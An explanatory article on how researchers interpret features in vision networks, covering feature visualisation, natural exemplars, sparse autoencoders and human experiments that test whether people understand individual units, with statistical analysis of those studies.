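# Which features of vision networks people can interpret from images, and why some resist human concepts

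## Feature maps, units and the pictures used to explain them

A vision network is a neural network that processes an image layer by layer to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers are mostly right. No one designs the layers by hand, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a particular part of the network responds to. They usually collect the images that activate that part most strongly and look for what the images have in common.

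People can interpret some feature maps at a glance. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found one in a network that responds to human and animal faces across changes of size, pose and lighting. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a feature map in another network that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and it is hard to name a single concept that covers all three. Both networks learned from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs. The question is why people can interpret the first feature map but not the second.

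### From an image to a single number

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation until the filter has passed over the whole image. The sums, arranged by filter position, form a new grid called the *feature map*. Each filter gives the layer one *channel*, which has one feature map for each image.

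Deeper layers do the same to the stack of feature maps below them, which is how a filter can come to respond to an ear or a wheel and not only to an edge. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues examined, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, and each feature map is 13 by 13. The maps keep the layout of the photograph, so a face in the upper left raises the values in the upper left of the face channel's map. (ImageNet has no category for faces, incidentally. The researchers' explanation is that spotting a face helps the network to settle on some other label later.)

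For example, a greyscale image might be five by five pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 2 for white. A three by three filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The filter fits into the image at nine positions, so the feature map is three by three. Its values are positive wherever the image gets brighter from left to right.

| Image | Feature map, row by row | Mean |
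|---|---|---|
| Long edge: two black columns on the left, three grey ones (brightness 1) on the right | 3, 3, 0 / 3, 3, 0 / 3, 3, 0 | 2 |
| White corner: black, except for a white patch at the lower right, two pixels high and three wide | 0, 0, 0 / 2, 2, 0 / 4, 4, 0 | 1.33 |
| Reversed edge: two grey columns on the left, three black ones on the right | −3, −3, 0 / −3, −3, 0 / −3, −3, 0 | −2 |

Averaging over the nine positions gives one number per image, which ranks the long edge first, then the white corner, then the reversed edge. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the photographs through Inception V1 (another name for GoogLeNet, the network with the cat, fox and car channel), took the spatial average of each feature map they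 studied, and sorted the photographs by it. They used the values from before the network sets negative numbers to zero, so the bottom of the ranking is informative too.

Averaging a feature map discards the location of the response and favours responses that cover a larger area. The white corner produces the largest single value in the table, 4, but has a lower average than the long edge because its response covers less of the map. If a feature occupies only a few pixels of a photograph, its response there has to be very strong for the photograph to rank at the top of the list.

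### Natural exemplars

The photographs at the two ends of such a ranking are called *natural exemplars*. Borowski and colleagues chose theirs from the 200 photographs at each end, less than half a per cent of the collection.

Showing people images that a channel does not respond to can help them understand what the channel detects. In the toy ranking, someone who saw only the long edge might conclude that the filter responds to any vertical edge, but the reversed edge at the bottom of the list shows that it does not.

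Photographs have the advantage of being the kind of input the network works on, but they also contain things other than the feature a researcher is trying to identify. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a channel activated by a picture of a bird on a branch. That picture alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. More photographs help if some show birds without branches, but a researcher still has to decide how many to look at, and a small set can leave out things the channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest images showed dogs and no flowers, although the channel also responded to the flowers on a patterned blanket.

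### Feature visualisations

The other kind of picture does not come from a dataset. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that there was no need to restrict the search to existing images. One can treat the whole thing as an optimisation problem and compute the image that activates a chosen part of the network most. They named the method *activation maximisation*, and its product now usually goes by the name of *feature visualisation*. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, the problem is to find

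$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

where *x* is an image, *a*(*x*) is the activation to be raised (for a channel, the mean of its feature map), and *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The solution *x*\* is the image for which the difference is greatest.

The search normally starts from random noise. At every step the computer works out, for each pixel, how fast *a* and *R* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and then nudges all the pixels together:

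$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}$$

The two ε's set the size of the steps. The procedure is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It finds a nearby maximum, but there may be a higher one elsewhere. Different random starts also tend to produce similar pictures, which can miss some of what a channel responds to if it responds to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues address this by optimizing several pictures at once, with an added term in the objective that favors differences between them.

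One reason for the penalty is that, without some limit, the search can raise the mean simply by increasing the contrast. In the toy case, doubling the brightness of the long edge raises its mean from 2 to 4, though the picture is no more of an edge than before. Erhan and colleagues therefore held the overall magnitude of the image (its norm) constant, while later work subtracts a penalty.

The bigger reason is noise. Without constraints, the search finds fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues show one that the network classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would see a pepper or anything else in it. These patterns resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Nobody seems to fully understand why they form. Olah and colleagues attribute them partly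 to layers that skip or pool positions, because these layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradients that the search follows.

*R* typically penalises extreme pixel values, large differences between neighbouring pixels, or both. Many methods get the same effect without subtracting a penalty. Yosinski and colleagues blur the image slightly between steps. Olah and colleagues randomly shift, rotate and rescale it before each step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact alignment gains little. They also adjust the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels. Borowski and colleagues tested pictures made with this last method, and for those pictures the *R* in the formula is best read as shorthand for these techniques.

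Researchers hope to use computed images to separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. If the channel responds to the bird, the computed image need not contain a branch. But every constraint that makes the image legible is also a researcher's choice about how it should look, and this is only one of several ways synthetic images can mislead.

### Units, features and directions

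A *unit* is a single piece of a network that a researcher tries to interpret. It can be one neuron, which in a convolutional layer means one position in one feature map. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) notes that researchers often treat a whole channel as the unit instead, and most of the evidence about convolutional networks concerns channels. A *feature* is the property of an image that the unit responds to, such as the brightening from left to right in the toy case. Some authors use the two words interchangeably, which causes no confusion as long as each unit responds to one thing.

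The channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars is a *polysemantic unit*, one that responds strongly to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units, so features have to share units. If this hypothesis is true, we would expect to see polysemantic units.

If features share units, the natural place to look for them is in a *direction*, a weighted combination of the units in a layer, rather than in a single unit. Suppose a layer had only two channels, A and B. Each image would then give two means, which could be plotted as a point on a graph with A on one axis and B on the other. Each unit is an axis of this graph, and a direction is any line through the origin, such as 0.6 times A plus 0.8 times B. This sum also gives one number per image, so a researcher can rank photographs by it or run activation maximisation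 on it, just as for a channel. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black and white to a unit for mosaics and got a picture of a black and white mosaic.

A real layer has infinitely many directions, most of them of no particular interest. To choose among them, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the layer's activations as accurately as possible as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, applied sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and have no convolutional feature maps. For most of these networks, the dictionary held 7,680 directions, ten times the number of units in the layer, and only 38 could be active for any one patch. Researchers hope that this limit gives each direction a single meaning.

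### What "interpretable" can mean

People may mean different things when they call a feature interpretable. The oldest of the human experiments tested whether people could predict a unit's response. A participant studies the pictures for a unit and then says which of two new photographs activates it more. Zimmermann and colleagues define a unit's interpretability score as the share of these answers that are correct. Participants don't have to describe the feature in words, which makes the test easy to run and score but also lets them succeed with very little understanding. Colin and colleagues reproduce a trial in which the images that activate the unit least show that it is not a corn detector. That is enough to answer correctly, even though it is hard to say what the images that activate it most have in common.

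Researchers can instead test whether a person can point to what activates a feature. Colin and colleagues have participants click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image, and call the result *localizability*. They score each click against a heatmap that estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the activation. This estimate matters because content in one part of an image can activate a feature in another. In a transformer, each patch's activations can draw on information from the whole image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features whose most active patches are scattered across the image, and argues that marking those patches does not explain the features. It proposes tracing each active patch back to the parts of the input that drive it.

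Another approach is to ask people to describe a feature in their own words. Colin and colleagues use *semanticity* to mean how well people can do this. They score each description by how well it fits the images that activate the feature most strongly, and they check whether people working independently wrote similar descriptions. Both checks are needed because people can agree on a description that is wrong.

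The face channel would probably do well on all of these. The cat, fox and car channel is a harder case. Someone who had seen all three kinds of image among its exemplars could predict a strong response to a new photograph of a car, and could very likely click on the car, but could name the feature only by listing cats, foxes and cars.

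## How researchers test whether people understand a feature

One way to test whether people understand a feature is to ask them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a study in which 16 students with no special knowledge of the field looked at pictures for each feature and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they record people's impressions, which can be a poor guide to what they can do. Borowski and colleagues asked people to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitive they found feature visualisations of three feature maps as explanations of the photographs that activate those maps. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged near neutral. Yet in the main experiment, the same people did far better than guessing when they used feature visualisations to answer questions about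 feature maps. Researchers who want firmer evidence therefore give people a task with right and wrong answers.

### A trial, step by step

Participants in the main experiment sat in a darkened chamber with their chin on a rest, 60 centimetres from a screen. The screen showed 20 images, all for the same feature map of GoogLeNet. Nine minimal reference images, which activate the feature map least, were on the left, and nine maximal reference images, which activate it most, were on the right. The two query images in the middle were always photographs, one from each end of the ranking by activation. The participant had to decide which one also activates the feature map strongly.

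Each query image came with the numbers 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident), and participants clicked a single number to record both their choice of image and their confidence in it. They had no time limit, though the computer timed them. A green box then marked the correct image, and the next trial began with another feature map. The researchers told people who had never worked with neural networks that the maximal images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

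These lay participants later said the feedback had helped them learn new strategies. Since the feature map changed from trial to trial, they were probably learning how to do the task in general and not much about any one feature.

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments. The first had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 feature maps. The researchers drew 36 of these at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of GoogLeNet's nine blocks, and picked the other nine by hand because those looked interpretable. The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and 80 feature maps from five of the nine blocks. Experts did no better than lay people.

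The reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations, and part of the first experiment used none. Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs, somewhat less often with feature visualisations, and only about half the time without reference images. The last result shows that participants could not work out the answer from the two query images alone.

Both queries came from the far ends of the ranking. The minimal query was always among the 20 weakest of the 50,000 photographs. The maximal query should have been among the 20 strongest, but a bug in the code moved it to between 91st and 110th place, still well within the top half of one per cent. The bug also cut the pool of photographs at each end from 200 to 110. The researchers used extreme queries because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach with these pictures. They also gave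 each participant different photographs so that the result for a feature map would not depend on one particular set.

### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to test 767 units from nine networks. Each worker had to get through practice trials, then did 40 real trials mixed with five easy ones to catch inattentive workers. The queries were the photographs in the dataset that activated each unit most and least, which makes the task as easy as possible.

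The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the networks with slightly less extreme queries, starting with photographs that activated a unit more than 99% of the dataset did (the 99th percentile). The reference images still came from the very ends of the ranking. Accuracy dropped steeply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. The units that people had found easiest with the extreme queries did not reliably hold up best.

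The harder version could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one kind of content and fairly strongly to another, because the reference images would show only the first and participants would have no way to recognise the second. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the units' activations over the whole dataset. Separate kinds of content might have produced separate peaks, but they found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and they concluded that the comparison was fair. The single peak supports their conclusion but doesn't quite settle it, since two kinds of content can activate a unit over overlapping ranges and produce only one peak. Either way, a high score with extreme queries means that people can tell a unit's strongest photographs from its weakest, but not that they could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

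### Getting the answer by exclusion

Participants can also do well with the extreme queries for the wrong reason. When Borowski and colleagues interviewed people after the experiment, a few said the minimal images had given them a crucial clue. If they could easily see which query belonged with the minimal images, they knew the other one was the answer. Participants can use the same strategy to solve the trial with the unit that is plainly not a corn detector.

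It is hard to tell from accuracy alone how often this happens, because minimal images can also help people understand the feature, as the reversed edge did in the toy ranking. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images and whether they included minimal ones. Participants were right 73% of the time with a single maximal photograph and 91% with nine maximal and nine minimal ones. Part of this gain may come from understanding the feature better and part from exclusion, but the experiment can't separate the two.

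Colin and colleagues separated them by keeping the minimal images but replacing the maximal ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Anyone who relied on understanding the feature should then have scored 50%. They tested two networks from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. For ResNet-50, 62 participants still answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly (51.3 to 55.9).

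Both results are above 50% by more than luck would explain, and they differ from each other. If participants in the control spotted the query to reject in a share *q* of the trials and guessed in the rest, their accuracy would be *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. The 60.0% accuracy for ResNet-50 would then mean that they spotted it in 20% of the trials, and the 53.6% for ViT-B/32 would mean that they spotted it in about 7%.

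In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control result from its original score, ViT-B/32 has the higher score.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images in place of the maximal ones | 60.0% | 53.6% |
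| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the distance from the control result to 100% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(They give the second difference as 27 points. The first version of the study by Colin and colleagues, from May 2026, put the control result for ViT-B/32 at 53%, which explains the discrepancy.)

The reversal depends on the choice to subtract, however. Suppose instead that participants understand a unit in a share *u* of the trials and always answer those correctly, and that in the rest they do as well as people did in the control, with accuracy *b*. The overall accuracy *a* is then *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, which gives

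$$u = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

On this calculation, shown in the last row of the table, the two networks are level. It isn't obvious which calculation is better, because people in the control could rely only on exclusion and may have tried harder at it than people who saw informative images. The control gives good reason to distrust ResNet-50's three-point lead, but I would not take it as evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

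The control results are also averages over many units, so researchers can't use them to correct a single unit's score. Exclusion is much easier when a unit's weakest photographs all show corn than when they have nothing visible in common.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, had already pointed to this problem, which they call a semantic confound. They kept the forced choice but varied how they selected the contrasting images on the left. They describe the task as measuring *visual coherence*, meaning how reliably people can see a common pattern in the strongest images and recognise it in a new one.

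Choosing the right query image does not necessarily mean that a person understands the feature. Borowski and colleagues explain on their project page that the task amounts to asking which query looks more like the images on the right. Colin and colleagues describe a later version without participants, in which a program picks the query using measurements of image similarity. Its scores correlate strongly with people's scores. A participant could likewise choose correctly for a unit that responds to leaves by matching two photographs on their overall greenness.

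### Pointing to the feature

Colin and colleagues, whose 2026 study was still under review, replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no second query to reject. Both tasks use directions from sparse autoencoders and begin with the same explanation. It includes a feature visualisation, nine natural exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar showing where the feature is active, but no minimal images.

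A method called RISE produces the heatmaps. It covers random parts of an image many times, records the activation each time, and gives a high value to pixels that tended to be visible when the activation was high.

To score a click in the *localizability* task, the researchers compute a heatmap for the new photograph too, smooth it, and look up the value under the click. They convert this value to a percentile rank *p*, the share of pixels in the heatmap with an equal or lower value.

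Percentile ranks alone would not be comparable between features. If a feature responds to one small spot, most of the heatmap is close to zero, and even a pixel at the 80th percentile may lie in the background. If a feature responds to half the photograph, the 80th percentile is well inside the active region. Colin and colleagues therefore fix the middle of the scale at the heatmap's mean value, whose percentile rank they call *p*<sub>μ</sub>. The score is

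$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on the lowest value scores 0, on the mean 0.5 and on the peak 1. For example, suppose the mean is at the 70th percentile. A click at the 91st percentile covers 21 of the 30 percentiles between the mean and the peak, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the bottom and the mean, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

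Colin and colleagues call this scale chance-anchored, but random clicks average 0.5 only when the heatmap's mean is also its median. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and 30% would land above it and score 0.75 on average, for an overall average of 0.40. The general formula is 0.75 − 0.5*p*<sub>μ</sub>. Colin and colleagues stated in the first version of their paper that random clicks would average 0.5 for every feature, but removed the claim in the revision. The error puts features that respond to a small spot at a disadvantage, because the mean of their heatmaps tends to have a high percentile rank, which lowers the average score of random clicks.

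People don't click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object in every photograph would do well on any feature located there. The instructions warn participants that the feature need not involve the main object. A control with uninformative explanations, like the one for the forced choice, would measure how much clicking on the main object still raises scores.

The heatmaps are another weak point, because participants learn where a feature is active from RISE heatmaps and are then scored against RISE heatmaps. If these were wrong in the same way in every image, people could learn the error and still score well. To check, Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The average scores of all six networks fell by 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale but stayed above the midpoint. The ranking of the networks was broadly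 similar (a rank correlation of 0.71, which could still be chance with six networks). The clicks therefore seem to reflect something real about where the features are, but a feature's exact score depends on the method used to make the heatmaps.

A person can click on the right part of an image every time without knowing exactly what the feature responds to. For example, they may learn that a feature is always active on dogs' heads, but not whether it responds to the ears, the eyes or the fur.

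### Describing the feature

In the *semanticity* task, participants also rate their confidence in their description from 1 to 5. To score the *plausibility* of a description, Colin and colleagues use CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matching images and texts get embeddings that point in similar directions. The researchers cut a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the peak of the heatmap in each of the nine exemplars. If *t* is the embedding of the description and *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>9</sub> are those of the nine crops, then

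$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, c_i)$$

The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In CLIP, the cosine between a text and an image never comes close to 1, even when they match well. The scores in the study run from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from a different feature average 0.19.

Scoring descriptions against the crops favors more specific ones. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.31 against the whole photographs, but against the crops, "stingray" scores 0.26 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29.

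For *agreement*, a second network turns each description into an embedding of its meaning, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of descriptions of the same feature. The two scores and the confidence rating are most useful together. Low agreement with low confidence suggests that the pictures are ambiguous, whereas low plausibility with high confidence, which does occur, suggests that people have settled on a wrong reading. Confidence was only weakly related to plausibility and agreement, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.30, which is another reason not to rely on people's own reports of understanding.

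Suppose the nine crops for the channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars showed three of each, and the description "a cat's face" scored 0.30 against the cats and 0.19 against the rest. Its plausibility would be about 0.23, even though it correctly describes the cat crops. If another participant wrote "the front of a car", agreement would also be low. Low scores on both measures would correctly indicate that no single description fits, but the scores would be about as low if the nine crops had nothing visible in common.

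CLIP scores descriptions imperfectly, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. It may give low scores to accurate descriptions of things that captions seldom mention, such as the direction of stripes. It is also one of the six networks under study. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other networks that compare images with text. The new scores for individual descriptions had rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the old ones. The same network came last each time, so the broad result doesn't depend on CLIP.

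A more basic limit is that plausibility measures how well the description fits the crops, not how well it fits the feature's activations. If all nine crops show a bird on a branch, "a branch" may score well even if the feature responds only to the bird. Colin and colleagues argue that researchers currently have no reliable way to check free-form descriptions directly against the features of these networks. Researchers could perhaps give a description to a second person, without the pictures, and see whether it helps them find the feature in new photographs.

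### How many answers each feature gets

The studies differ greatly in how much they can say about any one feature, simply because of how they spread their participants.

| Study | Task | Responses per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Forced choice | 10 for each type of reference image |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Forced choice | 30 |
| Colin and colleagues | Localizability | About 1 to 3 on average |
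| Colin and colleagues | Semanticity | About 3 |

Colin and colleagues tested many features with few trials each because they wanted to compare whole networks, and a pilot had shown that testing more units gave a steadier average than testing each unit more thoroughly. For each network, they took 559 photographs and chose the three features that mattered most to the network's answer for each photograph. This produced 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. The average over all the trials can be quite precise even when a particular feature's score rests on a single click.

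The forced-choice studies have more data on each unit, but still not much. If 24 of 30 people choose correctly, the 95% confidence interval for people's true accuracy on that unit runs from about 63% to 90%. If 8 of 10 do, it runs from about 49% to 94%. If all ten people were guessing, eight or more would choose correctly about 5% of the time, so among 45 feature maps that nobody understood, two or three would probably look easy to understand.

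## What easy and difficult feature maps looked like in the first study

The accuracies of 92% with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations are averages over 45 feature maps, some of which were easier for people than others. Borowski and colleagues believed that their study was the first to measure how well people can predict activity in the middle of a network. They also sorted the feature maps by people's answers and looked for what the easy ones had in common. They described this in a short appendix about their first experiment, which had ten participants.

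In an informal analysis, the researchers counted the correct answers for each map, up to ten for each type of picture, then looked at the pictures and wrote down their impressions. Their explanations are therefore interpretations of the pictures rather than measurements. They also warn that the counts may be noisy because each is based on only ten answers.

The maps are named for their place in the network. GoogLeNet's nine blocks are called 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b, from earliest to latest. Each block has four branches. Three are named for the size of their filters (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth is the pooling branch, which first replaces each value with the largest one nearby.

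### Easy feature maps

For the easiest maps, all ten participants chose correctly with both types of picture. To Borowski and colleagues, these maps seemed to correspond to clear object parts or shapes, for example dogs versus humans, food versus cats, and round shapes versus angular ones. Some maps with eight to ten correct answers for each type of picture also had simpler cues, such as colour or texture.

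One map with a perfect score comes from the pooling branch of block 5a, near the end of the network. Its feature visualisations contain fairly clear bird-like shapes. It isn't typical, though, because the researchers had picked it by hand before anyone took part because it looked interpretable.

The phrase "dogs against humans" describes how the two ends of a ranking differ, not exactly what the map responds to. Suppose a map's strongest photographs show dogs and its weakest show people. A participant who sees one dog and one person in the middle of the screen can answer at once, whether the map responds to dogs, fur or snouts. A map can also be easy because its minimal images are distinctive. If they all showed people, the participant could answer by exclusion even if the nine maximal images had nothing visible in common.

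Minimal images can be this distinctive because a filter has negative weights as well as positive ones, so a photograph of a cat, for example, can produce a strongly negative value. The ranking keeps negative values, but the network sets them to zero before the next layer receives them. That layer therefore gets much the same input from the cat as from a photograph that barely affects the map. If food ranks at the top and cats at the bottom, "food against cats" describes the ranking well, but "food" alone better describes what the map passes on.

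### The two hardest feature maps

People did worst on the map from the 5×5 branch of block 4d when they saw feature visualisations, and on the map from the 5×5 branch of block 5b when they saw photographs. In each case, four out of ten answers were correct. Guessing would give five on average.

Neither map was difficult with the other type of picture. Nine of ten people chose correctly for the 4d map when they saw photographs, and nine of ten did for the 5b map when they saw feature visualisations. The query images were photographs in both cases, so the task stayed much the same apart from the explanation. These results suggest that people can understand both features when the explanation uses a suitable type of picture.

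Borowski and colleagues thought the difficulty came from the diversity of the reference images. They also struggled to identify any concept in the feature visualisations for the 4d map, so they did not know what to compare with the query images.

### Five suspected causes

After studying several maps, the researchers listed five things that seemed to make a map difficult, and more than one can apply to the same map. They illustrated the list with four maps. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for each map.

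| Feature map | With feature visualisations | With photographs | What it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4d, 5×5 | 4 | 9 | Diverse images and no common human concept, both in the feature visualisations |
| 5b, 5×5 | 9 | 4 | Diverse images in the photographs; no common human concept in the feature visualisations |
| 4a, pooling | 8 | 9 | Conflicting information in the feature visualisations; very small parts in both |
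| 3a, 3×3 | 7 | 8 | Low-level cues that look random in the feature visualisations |

*Diverse images* is the explanation with the best support, since both of the lowest scores come from picture sets that the researchers found diverse. Participants have to work out what nine images share, which is harder when the images are more varied. But the researchers knew the scores when they looked at the pictures, and they report no measure of diversity for the easy maps, some of which may also have had varied images.

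The evidence is mixed on whether a map is difficult when its images match no common human concept. The researchers give two examples of such images, the feature visualisations for the 4d and 5b maps. People did badly with the 4d pictures, but nine of ten chose correctly with the 5b ones. They evidently saw something there that they could recognise in a photograph, whether or not they had a name for it.

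In the example of *conflicting information*, the minimal feature visualisations for the 4a map contain eyes and limb-like shapes, and the maximal ones contain eyes and earthy colours. One participant's correct query image was a photograph of a frog, which has eyes, limbs and an earthy colour. The eyes don't help, because they appear in both sets. Someone who goes by the limbs would match the frog to the minimal images and get the trial wrong, while someone who goes by colour would get it right. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because the frog shares two with each set.

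Conflicting information makes one photograph difficult to place, but the participant only has to choose which of the two query images fits better. Suppose the other image showed a person in blue clothes against a white wall, with eyes and limbs but no earthy colours. Like the frog, it would share two properties with the minimal images, but it would share only one with the maximal images, while the frog shares two. The frog would then be the better choice, and the participant could work this out without deciding whether limbs or colour matters more.

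The map as a whole was not difficult, even though a single trial could be confusing. Eight people chose correctly with feature visualisations and nine with photographs, about average for each type of picture. Borowski and colleagues gave each participant a different query image, so only one person had the frog, and the others may have seen photographs with no such conflict.

The same map is the example of *very small parts*. The decisive features seem to be eyes, or round shapes in earthy colours. Participants' scores on this map show no sign that the size of these features held them back, although it might have caused trouble, since a person looking at a photograph of a frog is likely to notice the animal before its eyes. At least some participants were looking for small features, as they mentioned small objects and small local structures when the researchers asked about their strategies.

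The remaining suspected cause of difficulty is *low-level cues that look random*. In the example, from block 3a, the earliest of the nine, the feature seems to be whether stripes are horizontal or vertical. The researchers were surprised by how clear this was in the photographs and how unclear it was in the feature visualisations, where the orientation of the lines appeared random. Yet people gave almost as many correct answers with feature visualisations (seven) as with photographs (eight).

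Borowski and colleagues had expected feature visualisations to work better in early blocks than in late ones, but they did not. They suspect this is because they used the same optimisation settings for every block and included a term that favours differences between the pictures for a map. If a map responds to something as simple as stripes in one direction, the pictures have few ways to differ without including something irrelevant. If they are right, the problem is the method that made the pictures, and the feature itself may be easy to understand.

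Of the eight picture sets in the table, only the feature visualisations for 4d and the photographs for 5b led to scores far below average. Conflicting information, very small parts and random-looking cues are sensible guesses about what confuses people, but the researchers give no example of a map on which people did badly for one of these reasons.

### Impressions and correct answers

The researchers' impressions were also sometimes wrong in the other direction. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when participants identified the correct image, and did not know how participants had done it.

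One likely reason is that the researchers wanted to say what a set of images had in common, while participants only had to choose the query image that looked more like the maximal images. People can often see that two pictures are alike before they can say how. Besides small details, participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and orientations as cues, and four said that their first gut feeling about a feature visualisation was more reliable. Some will have answered by elimination. None of this requires a concept, so a researcher who looks for one and doesn't find it may wrongly expect people to fail.

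Comparing hand-picked maps with random ones tests such impressions more directly. The nine hand-picked maps came from the pooling branch, one from each block. The researchers took most of them from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published, but it had none from the pooling branches of blocks 5a and 5b, so they chose those two themselves. If experts can tell from the pictures which maps people will understand, participants should have done clearly better on these nine than on the random ones.

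Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked maps. For each type of picture, the researchers compared participants' accuracy on the two groups of maps with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether people's differences lean consistently one way. If hand-picking made no difference, a tendency at least as strong as the one they found would occur 59% of the time with photographs and 18% of the time with feature visualisations. When they analysed both types of picture together, the figure fell to 3.5%, below the usual 5% threshold. They conclude that hand-picking may have an effect, but a small one.

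The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each participant saw only nine hand-picked maps with each type of picture, so a single wrong answer lowered their accuracy on those maps by 11 percentage points. With photographs, accuracy on the hand-picked maps also couldn't have been much higher, since the average was already 92%.

Researchers tend to choose clear feature visualisations for publication, and critics had worried that this makes networks look more interpretable than they are. The small difference somewhat eases that worry, at least for this task. It also means that an expert's impression of how interpretable a map looks only weakly predicts how well people will do. The three maps whose feature visualisations participants rated for intuitiveness also came from the selection by Olah and colleagues, yet their ratings averaged near neutral.

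### How much ten answers can show

Some maps would have scored higher than others by luck alone. To see how much of the spread luck could explain, suppose that all 45 maps were equally easy, so that every answer had the same probability *p* of being correct. The number of correct answers *X* for a map then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of four or fewer is

$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{10-k}$$

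With feature visualisations, *p* is 0.82. The term for exactly four correct answers is 210 × 0.82⁴ × 0.18⁶, or about 0.0032, and the terms for zero to three raise the total to 0.0037. That is the probability for one particular map. But the researchers picked out the worst of 45, so the relevant probability is that at least one map does this badly:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0037)^{45} \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation with *p* = 0.92 gives the figures for photographs.

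| If all maps were equally easy | Feature visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one particular map scores 4 or fewer | 0.37% | 0.004% |
| Probability that at least one of 45 does | 15% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of maps with a perfect score | 6 | 20 |

The two hardest maps, 4d with feature visualisations and 5b with photographs, had the same score, but the 5b result is much stronger evidence that maps differ in difficulty. If all 45 maps were equally easy, at least one would score as low as four in about one experiment in seven with feature visualisations, and in about one in 500 with photographs. The maps may well differ in difficulty, but the 4d result is poor evidence of it. Luck is not a good explanation for the 5b result, since the probability would still be below 1% if the true average were 90% instead of 92%.

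Perfect scores are also weak evidence that a map is easier than the others. If all 45 maps were equally easy, two or three would probably still have ten correct answers out of ten with both types of picture. A description of the easiest maps may therefore partly describe maps that scored well by chance.

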